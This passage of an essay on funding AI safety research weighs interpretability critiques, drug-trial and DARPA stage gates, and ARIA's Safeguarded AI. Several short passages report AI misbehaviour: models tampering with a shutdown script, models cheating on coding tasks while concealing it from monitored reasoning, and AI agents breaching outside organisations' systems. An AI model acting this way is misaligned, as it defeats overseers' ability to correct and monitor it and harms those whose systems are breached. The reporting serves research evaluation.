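The second critique, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025), is an essay published in AI Frontiers two months after Google DeepMind's announcement. It argues that companies and institutes have spent millions of dollars over more than a decade with "roughly nonexistent" returns. Its examples include saliency maps and SAEs. It also cites a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, in which researchers spent months identifying components involved in one task. Those components explained the model's behaviour less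 well when the task's format changed slightly.

Hendrycks and Hiscott think the problem with mechanistic interpretability is inherent in its goal of explaining a model in terms a person can hold in mind. A leading model's parameters fill terabytes, while such an explanation might fill less than a kilobyte. So much compression would leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They would base the field's share of attention on its track record rather than on the sentiments of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers.

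Hendrycks isn't a neutral judge, because the essay recommends representation engineering, which he helped develop. This method reads and changes patterns of activity across many neurons without first explaining each part. His involvement doesn't make the criticism wrong, and the success of simple steering vectors in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit somewhat supports his preference.

Potts wrote *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) for a meeting that Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire organised. He replies to skeptics that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, because people built them and can inspect every part, and that biologists haven't given up on understanding living things. He also lists practical successes. In 2013, for example, two researchers used a new method for studying image classifiers to design one that beat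 the previous best.

But most of the successes that Potts lists made models more capable rather than safer, and he concedes that he still has no success story in safety. He discusses the version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. As far as the public knows, OpenAI noticed the problem in the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing the training and instructions, without finding what inside the model caused it. He says that if his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, he would rely on large teams testing its behaviour in the near term and make a serious long-term investment in interpretability.

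*Against blanket arguments against interpretability* grants that Segerie had three valid general reasons for doubt, but argues that a blanket critique must show that interpretability makes little difference in the vast majority of plausible futures. On this view, describing a reasonable future in which it does help is enough to answer the critique.

That reply works against the claim that interpretability is worthless, but it doesn't justify giving interpretability a fifth of the field. Justifying that share requires a comparison with what the same people could do elsewhere. The critics have a stronger case about interpretability's share than about its value, and the two sides disagree less about the share than they seem to. Nanda, who has trained many of these researchers, told Wiblin that people should expect the area to be disproportionately oversubscribed.

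### What an incident can justify

In 2026, AI agents broke into outside organisations' computer systems. OpenAI then expanded its monitoring of models' reasoning, and Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Both were reasonable responses to a problem that was more serious or urgent than people had thought, but the breaches were not evidence that monitoring models' reasoning would prevent further breaches.

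The evidence about that remedy comes from experiments, and some of it was already available in 2025. Nanda told Wiblin about an investigation of models that had interfered with a script for shutting them down while they were solving maths problems. A colleague read the models' written reasoning, which suggested that they interfered because a shutdown would stop them from finishing the task. He tested this by telling them that allowing the shutdown was more important, and the interference stopped completely.

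Other results are less encouraging. When Nanda's collaborators tested a model, it answered that magnesium had a higher atomic number than aluminium, then gave the opposite answer when they reversed the question. Its written reasoning supported each answer and never mentioned that the order had mattered. OpenAI researchers trained models to produce reasoning that looked innocent. The models still often cheated on programming tasks but stopped mentioning it in their reasoning.

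A company can still use the records of an incident to test a remedy. It could run its monitor on the transcripts of the breach, mixed with thousands of ordinary ones, and count the correct warnings and the false alarms. If the monitor would have caught the agents early without flagging much else, the company would have a good reason to expand it. The company would also need to test the monitor on agents it hadn't used during development.

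### When these are good reasons

Available talent can be a good reason to fund a bet. Nanda thinks people in AI safety overestimate how easily researchers can move between areas. He needs quick feedback to stay motivated and says he would be much less effective in another field. For someone with no strong preference, he recommends a more neglected area. Interpretability can also be a good way into AI safety for people who later do something else. Segerie uses it in his classes for that purpose, although he thinks most students should move on.

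Low cost can justify funding many prototypes, because a funder can stop after a small loss, but it doesn't justify a large programme. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a six-month project costs $50,000 and has a 2% chance of finding something worth $10 million. The expected benefit is $200,000, so the project is worth funding even though it will probably fail. A team that costs $5 million would need at least a 50% chance of the same discovery to break even.

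Interpretability's low computing needs could also become more valuable. Nanda expects computing power to become the main constraint on research if AI systems take over much of the thinking and programming. That would favor interpretability over work that requires training large models.

### Would it have grown anyway?

To judge how much a programme's growth depended on evidence, people can ask whether it would have grown if the key result had been negative. They can't observe that directly, but they can look at whether the programme grew before the result arrived and whether it grew after a bad one.

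Redwood's work on its injury filter responded to evidence, because the team moved to other work when the filter turned out weaker than it had hoped. OpenAI's Superalignment pledge came before its weak-to-strong results, so the pledge can't have depended on them. In interpretability, evidence affected investment in SAEs, as Google DeepMind reduced its basic research on them after poor results. Support for the wider field has depended much less on any one method. Students were crowding into interpretability before the main SAE results, and Google DeepMind kept its interpretability team after its own poor results with SAEs.

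A similar question can help distinguish the other reasons for growth. If good teaching explains why students choose interpretability, then an equally good course on AI control should attract many of them. If they still choose interpretability, a better explanation is that they find its problems appealing or believe it is more promising. To test the effect of free tools, one could compare how often researchers study a method before and after someone releases free software for it, provided no important result came out at the same time.

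What outsiders should conclude from a programme's growth depends on how likely it was to grow after a negative result. Suppose they think a key result is equally likely to be positive or negative, and the programme would grow 90% of the time after a positive one. If it would also grow 80% of the time after a negative result, seeing it grow should raise their confidence in a positive result from 50% to only 53%. If it would grow just 20% of the time after a negative result, their confidence should rise to 82%. Newcomers who join a field because it is large may be treating growth that was likely either way as strong evidence of positive results.

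Talent or low costs may justify keeping a programme at its present size even if it fails the test. But when the people running it ask for more money, they should give those reasons and not cite a result that made no difference to their plans. They will probably answer the test's question more honestly before they know the result, because afterwards it is easy to believe that a different result would have stopped them.

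## Stage gates in drug development and defence research

Funders can use stage gates to decide in advance what would stop a project. At each gate, the project gets more money only if it meets written criteria. Drug companies use stage gates, and DARPA, the US defence department's agency for high-risk research, uses a looser version.

### From 1,000 drugs to 79

Before a company can sell a new drug, it normally has to test it on people in three phases:

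- Phase I gives the drug to a small group, often healthy volunteers, to find out which doses are safe.
- Phase II gives it to patients with the disease and looks for the first evidence that it works.
- Phase III compares it with a placebo or the standard treatment in a much larger group, usually assigned at random, to show that its benefits outweigh its harms.

A regulator then reviews the results. BIO, a US biotechnology trade group, measured how often drugs passed each stage in more than 9,700 development programmes from 2011 to 2020. It reports that a drug takes 10.5 years on average to get from phase I to approval (BIO, 2021).

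| Stage | Share that moves on | Left from 1,000 drugs | Chance of approval for those left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 52.0% | 520 | 15% |
| Phase II | 28.9% | 150 | 52% |
| Phase III | 57.8% | 87 | 91% |
| Regulator's review | 90.6% | 79 | approved |

Multiplying the four rates gives the overall chance of approval:

$$0.520 \times 0.289 \times 0.578 \times 0.906 \approx 0.079$$

Phase II removes the largest share of drugs because it is the first real test of whether they work in patients. Passing phase I raises a drug's chance of approval by only about seven percentage points, to 15%, while passing phase II raises it to 52%. Companies also drop some drugs for commercial reasons, so these rates don't measure only how well the drugs work.

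The success rate has since fallen. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* reports an overall rate of 6.7% for 2014 to 2023, with phase II still the main obstacle.

### Fewer extra heartbeats, more deaths

It takes years to see whether patients live longer, so medical researchers often use a proxy metric called a surrogate endpoint, which they can measure sooner and expect to track survival.

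After a heart attack, people often have extra heartbeats, and those who have many of them are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats, on the reasonable assumption that this would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that assumption by counting deaths. The organisers first gave patients the drugs and kept those who then had fewer extra beats, so everyone in the main comparison had already improved on the surrogate measure for survival. They then randomly assigned these patients to keep taking a drug or to take a placebo. Patients on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, died more than twice as often as those on placebo, and the organisers stopped that part of the trial early, in 1989.

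The extra beats predicted death, and the drugs suppressed them, but the drugs also affected the heart in other ways. Counting extra beats, however precisely, could not reveal those other effects, so only a trial that measured deaths could show the harm.

Genetic support is one early signal that predicts approval. A drug has genetic support when people born with a particular variant of the gene it acts on have an unusually high or low risk of the disease. Reviews of past programmes have found that drugs with this support are at least twice as likely to succeed. This makes sense because the variant is a natural experiment on the drug's target in people rather than in mice or cells.

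After a long run of failures, AstraZeneca reviewed its projects and began requiring more of them at an early stage, including better evidence that the target causes the disease and that the drug reaches the right tissue. It later reported that the share of its candidate drugs that got through phase III had risen several-fold. This is only a before-and-after comparison at one company, and the company was also running fewer projects by then, so the new criteria may not explain all of the improvement.

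### Eight questions and an exam

DARPA has no regulator to judge whether an idea worked. Its programme managers serve for only a few years and its programmes have planned end dates, so continuing a bet requires a new decision. Managers commonly divide a programme into phases separated by go/no-go milestones, which are results a team must reach to keep its funding.

To decide what to start, the agency uses eight questions that George Heilmeier wrote when he ran it from 1975 to 1977. As set out in DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism*, they ask researchers:

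1. what they are trying to do, without jargon
2. how people do it today and where current practice falls short
3. what is new in their approach and why it should succeed
4. who would care if it did
5. what the risks are
6. what it will cost
7. how long it will take
8. which mid-term and final "exams" will show whether it worked

Answering the second question requires a baseline, and answering the eighth requires a gate. MIRI's 2018 case for expanding gave thoughtful answers to most of the other questions but didn't include a test whose results outsiders could assess.

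### Did explanations help anyone?

DARPA's Explainable AI programme is a useful comparison for interpretability because it had a similar aim and tested its methods on people. It sought to build AI systems that could explain their decisions to someone relying on them, such as an intelligence analyst or drone operator.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016) set out a plan for a programme in two phases. In the first, each team would test its system on a problem of its own choosing. In the second, all the teams would work on the same problems, set by an independent evaluator. Gunning expected to pay each team between $800,000 and $2 million a year. The programme started in May 2017 with 11 teams building systems and a twelfth studying the psychology of explanation. The first phase lasted 18 months and the second was to last 30.

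Gunning separated five things that an explanation might improve:

- how satisfied users are with it
- how well they understand the system, for instance whether they can predict what it will do next
- how well they do their own task
- whether they trust the system when they should
- whether they can find and correct its errors, which counted as extra credit

The evaluator was the Naval Research Laboratory. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha write that people would use each system with full explanations, partial explanations and none, and a control group would use a leading system that had not been designed to explain itself. The control is important because making a system explainable might make it less accurate. If researchers only compared the same system with and without explanations, they could find a benefit and still have built something less useful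 than an ordinary system.

*Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of DARPA slides by Turek, summarises the findings of the user studies, which had about 12,700 participants, 1,900 of them guided by a researcher. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved people's performance only if the task was hard enough for them to need help. They were most useful when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual, but the effort of interpreting them could also make people do worse.

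A gate based on user satisfaction would therefore have passed methods that didn't help anyone do their job. Understanding the system wasn't enough either. In one study of chest scans, examples chosen to explain the AI's decisions let radiologists predict its answer better than they could predict whether the patient had a collapsed lung. Being able to predict the AI's answer is useful for checking it, but doesn't show that the radiologists' diagnoses improved.

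In work similar to an auditing game, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University looked for poisoned classifiers, which give wrong answers when a hidden trigger is present. A person using the programme's tool did better than the automated systems of the time. Measuring the tool's contribution would also require knowing how well the same person does without it.

Turek's summary doesn't give an average effect on performance, so it is hard to tell how much the programme helped its users. But it can show when explanations help and when they hinder, because DARPA planned from the start to measure satisfaction and performance separately.

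### A British programme changes course

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the UK government set up to fund high-risk research, has tried staged funding for AI safety. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024. It originally aimed to have powerful AI produce narrower systems, such as a controller for an electricity grid, along with mathematical proof that they would stay within agreed safety limits. A "gatekeeper" would allow only systems with such proof to be used. One part of the programme would build the mathematical tools, another would train AI to use them, and a third would apply the results.

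ARIA planned to narrow the field of applications as it learned more. First-phase teams would study customers' needs and design tests, and then an estimated two to four groups would advance to a second phase with much more money. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports nine first-phase teams.

ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit organisation for the AI training. Its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), is one of the better examples of a gate in this field. Applicants had to propose a quantitative measure for each of four technical objectives and find out how well off-the-shelf tools scored on it. They also had to predict how scores on each measure would change over two years, both from their own work and from general progress in AI.

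That last request addresses a problem drug companies rarely face. A disease doesn't usually get easier to treat during a trial, but off-the-shelf AI models may become able to do a research team's task before the team finishes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these models solve 20% of a set of problems today and a team promises to reach 60% in two years. If off-the-shelf models will reach 55% by then, the £18 million buys five percentage points rather than 40.

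In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), programme director David Dalrymple recalls telling two colleagues, shortly before applications closed, that he would more likely than not select nobody, because he now expected many of the capabilities to arrive soon by default. One of the colleagues asked why they didn't stop, the chief executive agreed, and ARIA cancelled the award.

ARIA later announced on the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, that the original applications will have no second phase, although existing projects can finish and a few may get extensions. ARIA had wanted to demonstrate a safer way to give people access to powerful AI than an open-ended chatbot. That made most sense if companies would hold back their riskiest models, which ARIA says they have not done.

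Nora Ammann, who took over as director, published a new plan, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. It moves the £18 million to the mathematical tools and makes cybersecurity the first application. Ammann adds that countries have become less likely to agree on a gatekeeper in time. Her precedent for the new direction is an earlier DARPA programme, in which software with mathematical proofs of correctness withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter. Writing such proofs for large systems took too much work, but AI might now change that.

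Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* describes a new funding call that opened in September 2026 and offers £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team. Teams will work in shorter, eight-week cycles, and a separate group will attack what they build. ARIA may fund nobody in a given round.

If Dalrymple's forecast was right, cancelling the £18 million award was probably right too, and ARIA did it quickly. But the decision came from a conversation rather than a stage gate. Dalrymple cites the last four or five frontier models, which had exceeded his expectations, and METR's measurements, which had shown the same trend. He doesn't say how slow progress would have had to be for the award to continue. ARIA could have set that threshold in June, when it asked applicants for the same forecast. The original approach also remains largely untested, since ARIA ended it for reasons other than its results.

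### Two weeks to find a signal

Google DeepMind's interpretability team uses much smaller gates. A project starts with a "North Star", a goal that, if achieved, would directly help advanced AI go well. Because that goal usually concerns future models, the team picks a proxy task it can measure on current models. It checks this choice by asking whether success on the task would make its members more confident that they were making progress towards the goal.

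For example, developers may want to fine-tune a model on data that contains a misleading cue they can't remove, such as signs that the model is in training. The team supervised a project that used a strict version of this problem as its proxy task. The cue appeared in every training example, and the researchers had to stop the model from learning it without changing the data. After several ideas failed, they succeeded by removing the unwanted concepts from the model's activations during training.

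For any task, the team first tries the simplest methods, such as prompting, reading the model's written reasoning and training a linear probe. It develops a new method only if those fail.

Some projects start from curiosity, with no proxy task. The team gives these a fixed period, ideally two weeks, and talks to someone outside the project at the end. The researchers must then find a task on which their insight makes a difference that they can describe in more than interpretability's own terms. Saying that an SAE feature seems to represent awareness of being tested is weak evidence, but it is better to show that a vector made from test-related prompts changes how often a model commits blackmail. If they haven't found a task, they may extend the work once, for another fixed period.

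In one such project, researchers compared a model trained to reason step by step with the version it started from. The two differed most at the start of certain sentences, especially those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model backtracked to check its work. This suggested that the original model could already backtrack but didn't do so at the right times. The researchers then generated text with the original model, using the reasoning model only to determine when to backtrack, and recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. They hadn't planned this test in advance, but it could easily have failed.

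### Four gates for sparse autoencoders

If a funder had written gates for SAE research at the start, each controlling the move to a more expensive stage, the gates might have looked like this.

| Gate | Criterion | Baseline | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023, before work on language models | finds 90% of the known features in artificial data | the same method on data with no such features | stop if it fails after three months |
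| Late 2023, before mid-sized models | raters who don't know the source find its features clearer | single neurons, and features from a model with shuffled weights | return to small models if raters see no clear difference |
| Spring 2024, before the largest models and a full team | wins by a clear margin on three of ten practical tasks chosen in advance | prompting, linear probes and simple steering vectors | allow one three-month retry, then keep only a small group |
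| Mid-2025, before any new expansion | investigators find hidden flaws in several models more often with it | chatting with the model and searching its training data | keep existing SAEs as tools and train no larger ones |

Sparse autoencoders would have only partly passed the first gate, because the team had found the known features but hadn't run the baseline. Running it would have taken little time, so a funder could have asked for it and waited for the result.

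They would have passed the second because of Anthropic's blind ratings and its check on a shuffled model, though a careful funder might have wanted more than one rater.

Nobody ran the third test in 2024, but SAEs would probably have failed it, judging by the comparisons with simple methods that researchers published in 2025. The tests were possible in 2024 because Google DeepMind had already trained SAEs on models with up to 7 billion parameters. Even with the retry, the funder would have had an answer by that summer, about eight months before Google DeepMind withdrew from basic SAE research.

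The evidence available by mid-2025 was not enough to pass the fourth gate, because the best result came from a single flawed model. The AuditBench results from the following year would not have changed that.

These gates rely heavily on hindsight. Anyone who has read the later studies knows to demand linear probes as a baseline and to ignore reconstruction. In 2023 a sensible funder could have required an SAE to preserve 90% of a layer's benefit to the model's predictions, and Anthropic's largest SAE would have passed. That gate would have been precise and easy to measure, but it would have led the funder to spend money on the wrong work. The funder might also have chosen ten tasks that happened to suit SAEs.

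Hindsight could also make the third gate look better than it was, because its tasks wouldn't have tested whether SAEs help with discovery. A funder who closed the programme entirely in 2024 could have lost that use of SAEs, so the stopping rule keeps a small group, much as Google DeepMind kept SAEs as a tool.

### What alignment lacks

CAST could overturn a widely held belief because everyone agreed that deaths were what mattered, and researchers could count them. Alignment has no such endpoint, so people with different goals for it could disagree about whether the same result meant a method had passed.

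Alignment research also has no phase III for the systems that worry people most, because those systems don't exist yet. A method that works on present models has at best passed something like phase II, and 48% of drugs that pass phase II never reach approval, even though phases II and III test the same drug for the same disease in the same species. There is no good reason to expect alignment results to carry over more reliably from today's models to far more capable ones. When the available proxy tasks for a question are very poor, Google DeepMind usually advises waiting until models are capable enough to study it. This avoids false confidence, but it assumes that there will still be time once those models arrive.

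Drug companies can also choose better criteria because there are records of thousands of earlier programmes that succeeded or failed. Researchers could use those records to test whether genetic support predicts approval. No comparable record exists for alignment, so a funder has to guess which early signals to include in a gate.

Strict gates can also end good projects that develop slowly. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which did the work on test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, finds objective tasks useful for checking a result but not much help in reaching it. A project Lindsey supervised began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. The researchers explored for a month or two without a clear goal before finding a direction in the model's activations that seemed to represent the character. Only then could they ask practical questions, such as whether strengthening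 it makes a model harder to jailbreak. A firm two-week limit might well have ended the project. Google DeepMind accepts that looser rules make sense for Lindsey's team because it has unusually good judgement and early access to little-studied new models, but doubts that most researchers have these advantages.

A funder can decide how strict to make a gate partly by calculating how often useful and useless methods would pass it. Suppose a useless method has a 5% chance of winning any one task by luck. It would pass the third gate, which requires at least three wins in ten tasks, only about 1% of the time. Now suppose another method really helps on about 30% of tasks, and the test detects this 80% of the time. That method would pass only about 55% of the time. If the funder required two wins instead of three, the useful method would pass 81% of the time and the useless one 9%. These figures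 are hypothetical and treat the tasks as independent.

How strict a gate should be depends largely on what happens to a project that fails it. If a team of three carries on for another year without expanding, a strict gate does little harm to a slow idea. If the team disbands and its knowledge is lost, the funder should accept more false passes. Drug trials are strict at phase III partly because a bad drug can kill people who take it. A useless alignment method mostly wastes money and time, unless someone relies on it to declare a dangerous model safe.
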